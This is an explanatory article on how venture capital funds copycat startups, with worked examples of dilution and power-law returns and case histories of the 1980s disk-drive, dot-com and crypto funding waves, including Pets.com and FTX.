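# Venture funding of copycat AI startups, compared with the dot-com and crypto waves

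## How does venture funding work, and what counts as a copycat startup?

Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Fewer than one in 200 of the firms founded in the United States each year receive any. Yet venture-backed companies account for nearly half of American stock-market listings, according to *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a research review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021). Venture funding tends to come in waves. When a new technology catches investors' attention, funds often back many companies with nearly the same idea, as they did with disk drives, internet companies and cryptocurrencies, and are now doing with artificial intelligence (AI). People in the industry call these companies copycat or me-too startups, meaning that they closely resemble one another, not that they stole the idea. Funding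 so many similar companies may be wasteful, or it may just be how ideas are tested in an economy, depending largely on how venture funds make their money.

### The fund and its ten years

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. It raises a fund from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, who have no say in individual investments. The firm, as general partner, picks the companies. According to NVCA (2026), the American venture industry's trade body, a fund usually lasts ten years, with an optional extension of a year or two, and the firm receives an annual fee of 2% of the committed money plus 20% of the profits above an agreed threshold. On a $1 billion fund, the fee is $20 million a year, however the investments turn out.

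The firm calls for the limited partners' money in pieces as it finds companies, typically over three to five years. Cash comes back only at an exit, when the firm sells its shares in a company through a stock-market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) or an acquisition. Of the 1,463 American exits that NVCA counted in 2025, 1,396 were acquisitions and only 49 were IPOs, though the IPOs were worth nearly as much as all the acquisitions with a published price. Half of the companies that listed did so more than 7.85 years after their first venture funding.

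A venture fund's final results are unknown for most of its life. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, which covers 2,906 mostly small funds that use the company's software, shows that only a little over half of the funds started in 2020 had returned any cash to their limited partners by the end of 2025. For funds started in 2021, it was about a third. Some funds run far past their term. In late 2025, an official of the J. Paul Getty Trust, a limited partner, said it had holdings in funds 15 to 20 years old. A firm that wants to raise its next fund before the current one's results are known has to point to stakes it has not sold.

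### Rounds, valuations and dilution

Startups raise money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product, a Series A usually follows some evidence that customers want it, and Series B and later rounds pay for expansion. Several investors often share a round, and one of them, called the lead, negotiates the price.

Venture investors fund startups in rounds so that they can test an idea before committing the whole sum. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives an example. A project costs $110 to commercialise and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. Suppose one such project in ten will pass a test, and a project that passes has a 10% chance of success. After a pass, the expected value is $1,000, or $890 after paying the $110. Since a pass comes one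 time in ten, the test is worth running at any price below $89. An early round works like this test. It gives the investor information and the right to continue, which makes it possible to try ideas that would make no sense as all-or-nothing bets. The drawback is financing risk, which is the chance that a sound startup dies because nobody funds its next round.

Each round also puts a value on the company. The pre-money valuation is the value just before the new money goes in, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. For example, suppose a startup's founders hold all 8 million shares, and a seed investor puts in $2 million at a pre-money valuation of $8 million. Each share is worth $1, so the investor receives 2 million new shares. If a Series A investor later puts in $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million, the 10 million existing shares are worth $4 each,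 and the Series A investor receives 2.5 million new ones.

| | After the seed round | After the Series A |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $8 million | $40 million |
| New money | $2 million | $10 million |
| Post-money valuation | $10 million | $50 million |
| Total shares | 10 million | 12.5 million |
| Founders own | 80% | 64% |
| Seed investor owns | 20% | 16% |
| Series A investor owns | – | 20% |

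The founders' share has dropped from 100% to 64% even though they sold none of their shares, which is called dilution. They may not mind, since their stake is now worth $32 million on paper (64% of $50 million), up from $8 million after the seed round. The sums in this example are modest by current standards. NVCA puts the median pre-money valuation in 2025 at $16 million for seed rounds and $49 million for Series A.

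The percentages are slightly misleading because investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back first. If the company in the example sold for $15 million, the two investors would take back their $12 million and the founders would get $3 million, instead of the $9.6 million that a 64% share would have given them. Headline valuations don't account for this difference, so they tend to overstate what a company is worth.

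### Why missing a winner costs more than backing a failure

Most venture investments do badly, and a handful do so well that they pay for the rest. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites the standard figures, which come from two 2010 studies. The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found that about half of venture-backed startups returned nothing. William Sahlman of Harvard found that 85% of returns came from 10% of investments.

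Both figures are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. Only 22% of Hall and Woodward's companies were confirmed to be worth zero, and the total reaches a half only by including companies that had gone years without a new round. That is probably right, since startups seldom announce that they have failed, but it is an estimate. Kerr and colleagues draw milder numbers from the same 2010 work by Sahlman, with 8% of investments producing about 60% of the gross return. Their own calculation covers American startups first funded between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total return. This probably understates the skew, because they assumed that acquisitions with no published price had returned 1.5 times cost, and they suspect that most of those were fire sales. More recently, *AI, Megadeals,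 and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025), a note from the data company PitchBook, put about 80% of investments at or below their cost and fewer than 5% at 20 times cost or more.

The sources disagree about how steep the curve is and agree about its shape. What that shape does to an investor's incentives is easiest to see in an invented fund. It puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, $100 million in all, leaving fees aside:

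- ten companies return nothing;
- seven return their cost, $35 million together;
- two return three times their cost, $30 million together;
- one returns 40 times its cost, $200 million.

The fund ends with $265 million. If the partners had spotted one of the ten failures and put that $5 million into a company that only returned the money, they would have ended with $270 million. If they had turned down the one big winner and backed an eleventh failure instead, they would have ended with $65 million and lost a third of their investors' money. Missing the winner would have cost the fund $200 million, forty times the most it could lose on a single failure.

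A company with a 1-in-40 chance of being that winner is therefore worth its price, even if it has no other value. At those odds, its resemblance to five other startups is a weak reason to say no. The size of the winner matters as well as the hit rate. *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, a page by a16z, shows that investments returning more than ten times their cost averaged around 20 times at good funds and almost 70 times at great ones, though a16z is a venture firm with its own funds to promote.

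The argument is weaker when valuations are high and when the companies are alike, and booms tend to bring both. If the investor pays twice the valuation for the same company, a return of 40 times falls to 20 and the break-even odds double to 1 in 20. Lookalikes also diversify a portfolio poorly. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) points out that companies in one sector face the same economic and technological shocks. They are therefore more likely than a mixed set to succeed or fail together, so twenty companies with one idea may amount to few separate bets.

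The skew also appears across the whole market. According to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, the ten largest American unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) held 51.8% of all unicorn value in 2025, up from 18.5% in 2022. Such concentration is not new, since the share was 53.1% in 2016.

### Four kinds of resemblance

People use "copycat" for at least four different situations, and the differences matter for what happens to the companies.

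The plainest kind of copycat startup sells nearly **the same product** to the same customers as other startups, and each one's success comes partly at the others' expense. Even these copies are seldom exact. In the research that Janeway and colleagues review, early entrants offer slightly different versions of a new product because nobody, not even the buyers, knows yet which version buyers will prefer.

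**A known model moved to a new market** is the "Uber for X" pitch, such as on-demand dog walking or laundry. These companies copy a way of doing business but do not compete with each other, so a dozen could succeed. They could also all fail for the same reason, for instance because customers who like their dog walker book the walker directly next time and cut the company out.

Startups with **the same research plan** may have no products to compare. Two drug startups might target the same protein, or two AI laboratories might hope to build more capable systems with the same training method. They are making the same scientific bet, and this kind of resemblance is the hardest for an outsider to detect, because the plans are often secret and a one-page description of one would also fit the other. If the method doesn't work, it fails for all of them, and even if it does, it may not be worth much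 to any one company because its rivals have it too.

Another type is **a fashionable label on an unchanged business**. For example, a payroll-software company starts calling itself an AI company but keeps selling payroll software. It resembles the other types only in name, and its prospects are still those of a payroll-software company. Relabelling mainly distorts statistics, because counts of "AI startups" that rely on companies' descriptions of themselves include these businesses.

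A company can fit more than one of these descriptions. Calling startups copycats does not establish whether they will compete for the same prize, fail together or hardly affect each other.

### Google as one more search engine

In 1999 the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google. Yahoo! and AltaVista already dominated search, and a company founded by two students might well have turned out to be "just" another me-too investment, as Kerr and colleagues put it. When Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, it was worth over $4 billion, 320 times what the firm had paid.

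Bessemer Venture Partners, an older rival, missed the chance to invest in Google. Its partner David Cowan told the story in a radio interview, *The anti-portfolio* (Ryssdal, 2006). A college friend had rented her garage to Google's founders and offered to introduce him to them. When Cowan heard that they were building a search engine, he thought the world did not need another and asked how to leave the house without going near the garage. Cowan places this in 1999. According to Google's corporate history, the company had left that address by February of that year, so if the date is right, the conversation took place some months before the Sequoia round was announced in June.

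By Cowan's account, Google never pitched to Bessemer and he never met the founders, though writers often say he examined the company and turned it down. He rejected a category based on a one-line description, and at that level of detail Google was a copy. What made it better was how the engine worked, which the description didn't show. Another Bessemer partner dismissed Facebook for a similar reason, telling its co-founder Eduardo Saverin to move on because Friendster already existed, according to Fortune (2016). Rejecting startups because they seem strange is no safer. Union Square Ventures passed on Airbnb in 2009 because its partners could not picture air mattresses on living-room floors as the next hotel room.

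These stories cover only winners. Many search engines that looked unoriginal were unoriginal, and nobody keeps a list of the dull startups that investors were right to avoid. For better evidence, Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave each company at the first investment with the eventual returns. The correlation was 0.1, close to zero. The scores of companies that did extremely well were statistically indistinguishable from those of companies that failed or had mediocre results. The test covers only companies the firm chose to fund, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants. But they could not pick the winners among plausible candidates, a group that includes most lookalikes.

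### Boom, hot market and bubble

A *hot market* is a period when an unusually large number of startups get funding, or an unusually large amount of money is available to them. Anyone can measure it while it is happening. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, for example, compare periods by how many startups investors funded. *Boom* is a broader term for a steep rise in activity around a technology or industry, which can include new companies, new factories and rising share prices as well as venture rounds. Neither term implies that investors are right or wrong.

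A *bubble* is a rise in prices beyond what expected earnings can justify, followed by a collapse. This is hard to establish at the time, because expected earnings are a matter of opinion and any collapse comes later. In practice, analysts use the word more loosely, before any collapse. In a December 2025 note, Stanford judged that an AI bubble was likely, citing a sharp rise in prices, a market story that divided companies into AI and the rest, and investors' envy and fear of missing out. It also allowed that the leading AI companies might still be big winners.

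Many similar startups can also enter a market and then fail en masse without any investor having overpaid. Janeway and colleagues point to studies of 46 new products, from cars and television to penicillin, in which a rush of entrants gave way to a shakeout. Firms tried different versions, one design won, and those making something else left. Companies brought those products to market well before there was a formal venture industry.

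In theory, share prices can rise and crash in a way that looks like a bubble even when investors behave rationally. In a model by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, share prices of companies with a new technology rise on good news about its productivity. While the technology is used on a small scale, investors can diversify away its risks by holding other assets. Once the whole economy adopts it, they cannot, so they demand a higher return for bearing the risk and prices fall.

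## What happened in the disk-drive and dot-com waves?

The hard-disk industry of the early 1980s is the best-studied early case of copycat funding. Few personal computers had a hard disk at the start of the decade, but prices were falling and the drives soon became standard equipment. Sales to computer makers rose from $27 million in 1978 to about $1.3 billion in 1983, more than doubling each year on average. Early investors did very well. According to Reaction Wheel, a blog by the venture investor Jerry Neumann, the venture capitalist Dave Marquardt invested $500,000 in the drive maker Seagate in May 1980, and the stake was worth $20 million when Seagate listed in the summer of 1981.

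### Too many disk drives

Other funds wanted to back a company like Seagate, and they had money to spend. A rule change in the late 1970s had let pension funds invest in venture capital, and by Neumann's figures new commitments to venture funds grew from $218 million in 1978 to $3.6 billion in 1983. Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited*, count nineteen venture-backed disk-drive makers. Two-thirds of the investments came in 1982 and 1983, while the share prices of listed computer-hardware companies were soaring.

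With so many makers competing for the same customers, prices and margins fell sharply, but research costs did not. Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value. Many makers that were still private failed, and venture firms became very reluctant to fund computer hardware of any kind.

The count of 19 venture-backed disk-drive companies is low. Reaction Wheel lists 12 that started with venture money in 1981, 19 in 1982 and 22 in 1983, or 53 in three years. It also gives a figure of more than 70 competitors by 1983, but that covers the whole industry, with or without venture backing. The gap between 19 and 53 is harder to explain, since both are supposed to be counts of venture-backed companies. Perhaps the yearly figures count funding rounds, so that a company that raised money twice appears twice. Neumann also puts total investment at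 almost $400 million from 1977 to 1984, with $270 million of it in the last two years. If that is right, a good part of the money arrived after share prices had started to fall.

Investors also crowded into other fields besides disk drives in the 1980s. After the office-supply chain Staples took off, they put nearly $200 million into at least 16 such chains within two years. By 1990 hundreds of AI startups had used up hundreds of millions of dollars of venture money and produced only a few profitable listed companies. Market researchers had forecast annual AI sales of $4 billion by then, but generous estimates put the actual figure at $600 million.

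### Capital market myopia

In *Capital Market Myopia*, Sahlman and Stevenson (1985) blamed the disk-drive crash on investors' failure to consider the combined effect of their decisions. Each investment seemed sensible on its own, but together they gave the industry far more money than it could use and pushed share prices to unsustainable levels.

For example, suppose a market will soon be worth $1 billion a year and has room for five companies with $200 million in sales each. Twenty startups each write a business plan to win a fifth of it. Some company will probably reach that size, so an investor who studies one plan at a time may find nothing wrong with it. But together the plans add up to $4 billion of sales in a $1 billion market. Gompers and Lerner suspect that stock market investors made the same mistake, because they seemed to value each company as if it had no competitors.

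Sahlman and Stevenson thought that investors should have seen the problem coming. Forecasters at the time expected drive sales to grow to $4.5 billion by 1987, or about $64 million for each of 70 companies. An investor could do that calculation and still go ahead, hoping to own the winning company, because one big success can pay for many failures. But every new entrant makes that outcome less likely and, by forcing prices down, makes winning worth less.

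Bygrave, Lange and colleagues (2000), in *Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength*, re-examined the disk-drive industry fifteen years later. Sahlman and Stevenson had worried about American competitiveness as well as investors, but the outcome for competitiveness was better than they had feared. Only a handful of the startups survived, but by 2000 those few and IBM dominated the world market for hard drives. Bygrave and colleagues saw a parallel with the internet companies that were then collapsing, and predicted that Yahoo, eBay and Amazon would probably survive and dominate their own markets.

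This is a good answer to the worry about industry but a poor one to the charge against investors. A strong industry in 2000 did not help a fund that had backed one of the failures in 1983. The success of a handful of companies also does not show that it took 70 to produce them.

### Biotechnology in the early 1990s

The pattern recurred in biotechnology, with similar research plans instead of similar products. Gompers and Lerner report that in some cases dozens of companies with venture money were taking similar approaches to the same disease target. Between May and December 1992, the average valuation of privately held, venture-backed biotechnology companies was $70 million. Prices fell steeply in early 1993, and by that December only 42 of the 262 listed biotechnology companies were worth more than $70 million. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because a few very valuable companies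 can pull up an average. The crowding also led companies to duplicate each other's research, bid for the same scientists and sue each other over patents. Some closed when they could not raise another round, and others moved to less crowded fields and largely dropped their original research.

Gompers and Lerner also tested whether venture money does less for innovation during booms. They used patents in twenty manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992 and compared the effect of venture funding in ordinary times with its effect in the 1% of industry-years with the largest inflows. The effect was about 15% weaker in the boom years, a modest loss that suggests most of the extra money still did some good. However, twenty industries over 28 years make 560 industry-years, so the boom group contains only five or six, and the data end before the dot-com boom.

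### The internet money

Netscape, which made an early web browser, was only a business plan at the start of 1994. After its stock-market listing on August 9, 1995, it was worth nearly $3 billion. Financial History (2023) treats that listing as the point where enthusiasm turned into mania. The number of US venture firms rose from 136 in 1994 to 632 in 2000.

Gompers and Lerner explain that the web had created more good opportunities than the existing venture firms could finance, so the firms that were already active did extraordinarily well. Many people in the industry had warned in the mid-1990s that so much new money would ruin returns, but for several years it didn't. The firms' results then drew in far more money.

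The published totals differ. Salomon Smith Barney (2001), an investment bank, put venture investment in 2000 at $87.7 billion, while the news service VentureWire put it at more than $100 billion, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, a trade magazine. The table combines the bank's figures with MoneyTree survey figures from *Venture Capital Investing Flat in Q4* (PricewaterhouseCoopers, Venture Economics and the National Venture Capital Association, 2003). Its figures for money raised by venture funds come from *New capital committed to U.S. venture capital funds* (Science and Engineering Indicators, 2006).

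| Year | Raised by funds ($ billion) | Invested in companies, Salomon Smith Barney ($ billion) | Invested in companies, MoneyTree ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 12.2 | 9.8 | – |
| 1997 | 19.0 | 12.6 | – |
| 1998 | 29.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| 1999 | 62.8 | 46.3 | – |
| 2000 | 105.8 | 87.7 | – |
| 2001 | 37.9 | – | 41.3 |
| 2002 | 7.7 | – | 21.2 |

Internet companies received 39% of all venture money in 1999, and telecommunications companies another 17%, by Gompers and Lerner's figures. Meanwhile, promising work in energy technology, advanced materials and micromanufacturing was underfunded. The ".com" label alone had become valuable enough that some listed companies added it to their names.

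### Get big fast

Internet startups spent much of this money on growing as quickly as possible, a strategy known as "get big fast". They sold at a loss and advertised heavily, on the theory that the first company to attract many customers would keep them and could charge profitable prices later. The theory makes sense for some businesses. Buyers on an auction site such as eBay go where the most sellers are, and sellers go where the most buyers are, so a small lead tends to grow. A pet shop has no such advantage, because its customers gain very little from other pet owners using the same website.

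Investors applied the theory widely anyway. Venture firms invested $22.7 billion in the first quarter of 2000, against $6.2 billion a year earlier, according to a trade-association announcement carried by GoPride (2000). In the announcement, Steve Lazarus, a partner at ARCH Venture Partners, said average investments had risen because companies needed more capital "to establish a leading market position". When several rivals raise money on this argument, each one's advertising forces the others to spend more, and most of them will get nothing for the money because only one company can lead a market.

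### Pets.com and its rivals

Gompers and Lerner count nine internet pet-food suppliers competing for the same customers. The best known was Pets.com, which opened in 1998. The venture firm Hummer Winblad and the executive Julie Wainwright took it over in early 1999, and Amazon bought a 54% stake in its first venture round, which raised $10.5 million. The company became famous for its television commercials with a dog sock puppet.

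Pets.com went public in February 2000, selling 7.5 million shares at $11 each to raise $82.5 million. The share price rose as high as $14. In the second quarter, its first full quarter as a public company, it spent $17 million on advertising, almost twice its revenue of $8.8 million, according to Ernie (2017), who writes the newsletter Tedium. That summer it bought a rival, Petstore.com.

By the end of September, Pets.com had accumulated losses of $146.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pets.com Rolls Over, Prepares to Shut Down*. It had almost 570,000 customers, so its losses came to about $257 per customer. An analyst estimated that it needed at least $20 million more to keep going. On November 7, nine months after the listing, the company announced it was closing. *Pets.com at its tail end* (Richtmyer, 2000) reported that it laid off about 255 of its 320 employees and put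 its inventory, its warehouse equipment and the sock puppet up for sale. The shares finished the day at 22 cents. Amazon still owned about 30% of the company and valued the stake at zero.

John Hummer of Hummer Winblad later told Korn Ferry, a recruitment and consulting firm, that too few people were ordering online at the time and that most still had dial-up connections. An investor has some reason to blame the timing, but all nine suppliers also faced other problems. Bags of dog food weigh up to 40 pounds and cost a lot to ship, and customers who had run out did not want to wait days for a delivery. Backing several of the suppliers would therefore have done little to spread a fund's risk, and one that outlasted the others would still have had high shipping costs.

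### The turn in 2000

Internet shares returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. An index of them then fell from 1,030 to 430 between March 1 and April 30, 2000. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since 1999, but no single piece of news obviously explains such a fast collapse.

Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, point to expiring lock-ups, the agreements that stop founders, employees and venture funds from selling their shares for a set period after a listing, usually six months. A typical internet company sold only about a fifth of its shares when it listed, and lock-ups kept most of the rest off the market. Investors who thought the price was absurd could try to sell short, by borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. But there were few shares to borrow, which kept sceptics out of the market and left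 optimists to set the price.

Then many lock-ups ended at around the same time, and by the summer of 2000, almost $300 billion worth of internet shares had become free to sell. On average, the number of insiders selling shares in each company rose from fewer than one a month before its lock-up ended to about four a month afterwards. Ofek and Richardson argue that there were too few optimists to buy all these shares at the old prices, and that people who had bought only because prices were rising also lost interest once the rise stopped.

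*Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (Schultz, 2006) tested whether newly freed shares caused the crash in internet stocks, which fell 58% in the five weeks after March 10, 2000. If so, companies whose insiders were still barred from selling by lock-ups should have held up best. But their shares fell 61%, as did those of companies whose lock-ups were just ending. Shares of companies whose lock-ups had ended months earlier fell 54%.

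Schultz also found that internet stocks as a group did hardly any worse when many lock-ups were ending. This counts against a reply Ofek and Richardson could make, that heavy selling of some internet stocks destroyed investors' faith in all of them. In Schultz's highest estimate, lock-ups account for 13 percentage points of the fall, while 42 came from the decline of the whole stock market, to which internet shares were unusually sensitive. His case is stronger on the crash, though it doesn't explain why the whole market fell. Both studies found that a company's own shares tended to drop around the time its lock-up ended.

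Venture funds were exiting their investments at the same time. They distributed under $4 billion to their partners in the third quarter of 1999 and over $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, according to Janeway and colleagues. Funds often hand over shares instead of cash, so some limited partners probably received internet stock near its peak and lost money if they were slow to sell. By the last quarter of 2000, distributions were down by more than half, according to Buyouts' *US venture quarterly returns dip into the red*.

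When a company listed therefore mattered a great deal to its backers. A fund could make money on a weak company that listed in early 1999, because the fund could sell its shares before the crash. Pets.com listed in February 2000, and a standard six-month lock-up would have kept its backers from selling until August.

### The retreat

Venture investment fell more slowly than share prices. Salomon Smith Barney put it at $26.1 billion in the first quarter of 2000, $16.8 billion in the fourth, and $8.2 billion in the second quarter of 2001. VentureWire attributed most of the decline in late 2000 to a retreat from e-commerce.

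Fundraising by the venture funds themselves was even slower to fall. According to the National Venture Capital Association, venture funds raised $105.2 billion in 2000, nearly four-fifths of it after the end of March, when internet shares were already falling. This delay is typical. Gompers and Lerner note that a university endowment can take years to change how much it invests in venture capital, and that it learns late how its existing funds are doing. After the 1987 stock-market crash, the flow of money into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989.

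Startups that did find investors had to accept lower valuations. The median pre-money valuation was $24.5 million in 2000, $15.2 million in 2001 and $10.5 million in the first three quarters of 2002, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *2002 Venture Capital Market Review*. New companies had the hardest time raising money. Seed and first rounds fell from 55% of all financings in 2000 to 37% in 2002.

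Venture funds raised only $7.7 billion in 2002, 93% less than in 2000, but they still had money left from the boom and invested $21.2 billion. That investment total was about half the 2001 figure and almost the same as in 1998. It was nearly three times the $7.6 billion invested in 1995, the year Netscape went public, according to the National Science Foundation's table *U.S. venture capital disbursements, by industry category*.

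## What happened in the crypto wave?

Cryptocurrency startups went through two funding waves. In 2017 and early 2018, many bypassed venture capital by selling digital tokens directly to the public. In 2021 and 2022, venture funds supplied much of the money, often in very large rounds.

### Blockchain for everything

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. The computers all follow the same rules for adding entries, so no single bank or company controls the record. The oldest blockchain, Bitcoin, dates from January 2009 and mainly records payments in its own currency. A token is a unit that a blockchain lists under its owner's address. Whoever holds the secret key to that address can send the token to someone else without asking the issuer.

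In August 2013, a project called Mastercoin raised about $500,000 by selling a new token built on Bitcoin. Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, raised over $15 million in a similar sale a year later. In 2015 it introduced a standard format for tokens, so a startup could issue one without building its own blockchain. *Digital Tulips?* (Benedetti and Kostovetsky, 2018) counts 9 of these sales, known as initial coin offerings (ICOs), in 2015, 74 in 2016 and more than 1,000 in 2017.

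The idea was easy to pitch because almost every industry keeps records of who owns or owes what, and many pay a middleman to keep them. A founder could propose replacing the middleman with a blockchain in freight, music royalties or dentistry, and change little in the pitch but the industry's name. But a blockchain only protects a record from tampering and does not check whether it is true. If someone enters an empty shipping container as full, every computer on the network will copy the error. An ordinary database is also cheaper and faster when the parties trust one company to run it. The word "blockchain" still appealed to investors, and some listed companies added it to their names, as others had done with ".com".

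The DAO, in effect a venture capital fund built on a blockchain, raised about $150 million in 2016. Its token holders would vote on what to finance. That June, a hacker took about $60 million. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to an altered version of the blockchain that returned the money, but the fund never financed anything. Centra raised $32 million for debit cards that would let people spend cryptocurrency. In April 2018, the authorities in Florida arrested its co-founders, accusing them of inventing business deals and listing fictitious people on the company's website.

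### From white paper to resale

An ICO usually began with a white paper that set out the project's goal, its team and the schedule of the sale. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli (2019), in *ICO investors*, studied 306 ICOs that each raised more than $1 million between March 2016 and March 2018. The average company behind them was 1.6 years old and had 11 employees, and only about half had a product or prototype.

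The startups then sold their tokens. About two-thirds first held a private presale for larger buyers, at a median discount of 30%. In the public sale, buyers sent money, usually bitcoin or ether (Ethereum's currency), to an address the startup had published and received tokens in return. Nearly all the startups set a maximum for the sale, and a little under half also set a minimum, below which they would return the money. The average ICO drew about 4,700 buyers, and a typical buyer put in around $1,200.

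If all went well, an exchange listed the token, typically about two weeks after the sale ended, and buyers could then resell it. Shareholders in a venture-backed company usually wait years before they can sell.

Most of the tokens were utility tokens, which buyers could one day spend on the startup's product but which gave them no share of its profits. In theory, this let a startup find its first users and its first investors in one sale. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli used Ethereum's public records to check whether buyers were waiting for the product. On average, 49% of a utility token's buyers sold at least some of their tokens within 90 days, before the product had launched. Their net sales came to 42% of all the tokens distributed.

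Presale buyers had a particular reason to sell quickly. Suppose the public pays $1 for a token and a presale buyer pays 70 cents. If the token opens at 85 cents, the presale buyer can sell for a 21% profit, while the public buyer has lost 15%. Only 14% of the ICOs temporarily barred presale buyers from selling. Larger buyers tended to sell sooner, especially when the presale discount was big. Public buyers often took a successful presale as a sign of quality, but these early sales suggest they gave it too much weight.

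ICOs also lacked most of the safeguards that venture investors insist on. Venture funds nearly always hold preferred shares, often sit on the board, and invest round by round. Only 4% of the ICOs tied the release of the money to milestones, and only 4% left it with an independent custodian. Token holders had a vote in 18% of them, usually a non-binding one. Most buyers therefore paid for the whole project up front, without the test that an early venture round provides. Venture firms had invested in 26% of the startups before their ICO.

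### What the token buyers got

Estimates of the total raised in ICOs differ, partly because the websites that tracked them disagreed about which sales took place and how much they raised. Benedetti and Kostovetsky count about $12 billion from January 2017 to April 2018. For 2017 alone, the 306 ICOs that Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli studied raised $5 billion, while CryptoGlobe (2018), a trade site, estimates $6.6 billion for the whole market. By mid-2019, ICOs had raised over $30 billion in total, according to research that Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli cite.

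Early buyers seemed to do extremely well. Benedetti and Kostovetsky found that the 416 tokens that listed within 60 days opened, on average, 179% above the sale price. A few huge winners pulled up averages of this kind, and the median gain among all the listed tokens in their data was only 21%. Besides, only about a quarter of the 2,390 completed ICOs had led to a listing by the time of the study. The result depends heavily on what one assumes about the others:

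| ICOs included, with unlisted tokens counted as worthless | Average return |
|---|---|
| Listed within 60 days | +179% |
| Also those that raised money but did not list in time | +31% |
| Also those that reported raising no money | –28% |

Benedetti and Kostovetsky consider the last figure unrealistic, because many of those startups returned the money or never held the sale. They prefer to weight each ICO by the amount it raised, which gives a gain of 82% measured in bitcoin, even with the unlisted tokens counted as worthless. That weighting fairly reflects where the money went, but the gain assumes that buyers sold on the first day of trading. Cryptocurrencies as a group then lost about 85% of their value in 2018. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli tracked 250 tokens for nine months after their sales and found that the median token lost money. The average gain was 117%, but nearly all of it came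 from the rising price of ether, so buyers would have done about as well on average by holding ether.

Benedetti and Kostovetsky also estimated that 44.2% of the startups survived for four months after their ICO. They counted a startup as dead if its Twitter account was silent in the fifth month. The figure makes survival look worse than it was, because 694 of the roughly 1,550 startups had neither reported raising money nor listed a token, and some of those may never have held a sale. Without them, about two-thirds were still posting, though posting on Twitter is a low bar for a company that has raised millions of dollars.

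*The long-run performance of Initial Coin Offerings* covers 523 token sales that raised money in the United States and Europe between 2015 and 2021. About 12% of the companies failed, and 31% raised another round, listed on the stock market or were acquired. At least 57% did neither, and a company can make little progress for a long time without formally failing.

In *Initial Coin Offerings*, a study of more than 1,500 ICOs that together raised $12.9 billion, Howell, Niessner and colleagues (2020) found that startups did better if they disclosed more, committed credibly to the project and showed other signs of quality. They measured success by whether the business added employees and avoided failure, not by the token's price. A venture firm would have asked about these signs, and a careful buyer could have looked for them too, though 29% of the startups in Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli's sample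 did not state what they would spend the money on.

Governments began to act against ICOs while investors were still putting money into them. China and South Korea banned ICOs in late 2017, and American officials testified that nearly all tokens were securities, which would require registration.

### The venture funds' turn

When crypto prices soared again in 2021, venture funds supplied the money. They bought ordinary equity, tokens, or rights to tokens that a company would issue later. The most detailed totals come from Galaxy, a financial company that trades and invests in cryptocurrencies and so has a stake in the industry. It initially estimated venture investment in 2021 at $33 billion. Institutional Investor noted that this was more than in all previous years combined. According to Galaxy's *2021*, 69 rounds of more than $100 million accounted for two-thirds of the total.

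"Blockchain for X" startups also returned, with richer backers. The Information reported that the company behind Helium, a blockchain for wireless networks, raised $200 million at a $1.2 billion valuation in a round led by Tiger Global and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

| Year | Venture investment in crypto ($ billion) | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 (revised) | over 2,000 |
| 2022 | over 30 | – |
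| 2023 | under 10 | – |
| 2024 | 11.5 | 2,153 |
| 2025 | about 20 | 1,660 |

Crypto venture funding fell sharply during 2022, which the annual total doesn't show. As in the earlier waves, venture funds kept investing for a while after prices fell. By late July, bitcoin was down nearly 70% from its peak, yet they had already invested $18.3 billion that year, according to Fortune (2022). Then they pulled back, and Galaxy's *2022* reports that the fourth quarter was the weakest in two years.

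The recovery in 2025 was also less broad than it looks. Galaxy counted almost 500 fewer deals than in 2024, even though the total invested nearly doubled. Revolut, a digital bank for which crypto is one product among many, received $3 billion in 2025. Many crypto funds did not survive until the recovery. Fortune (2026) reported that Rob Hadick of Dragonfly, a crypto venture firm that had just raised a $650 million fund, spoke of a "mass extinction event" among its peers.

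The public did badly on tokens in this period. Blockworks Research's *One in Twenty-Four* tracked 2,114 tokens that had ended at least one month since January 2020 with a circulating value above $50 million. By June 2026, the median token had lost 97% of its value since first reaching that mark. Only 4.1% of those with at least six months of history had beaten bitcoin. The median 2020 token rose to about five times its starting price before falling, which gave buyers a chance to sell at a profit. Since 2023, the median token has never ended a month above its starting price.

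These figures do not show the venture funds' returns. A fund that bought a token privately at a tenth of its starting price and sold early could have made a large profit, even if public buyers later lost nearly all the money they put into it.

### FTX

Exchanges and other trading and lending companies received more than 40% of the venture money in 2021. FTX, an exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the most admired of them. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

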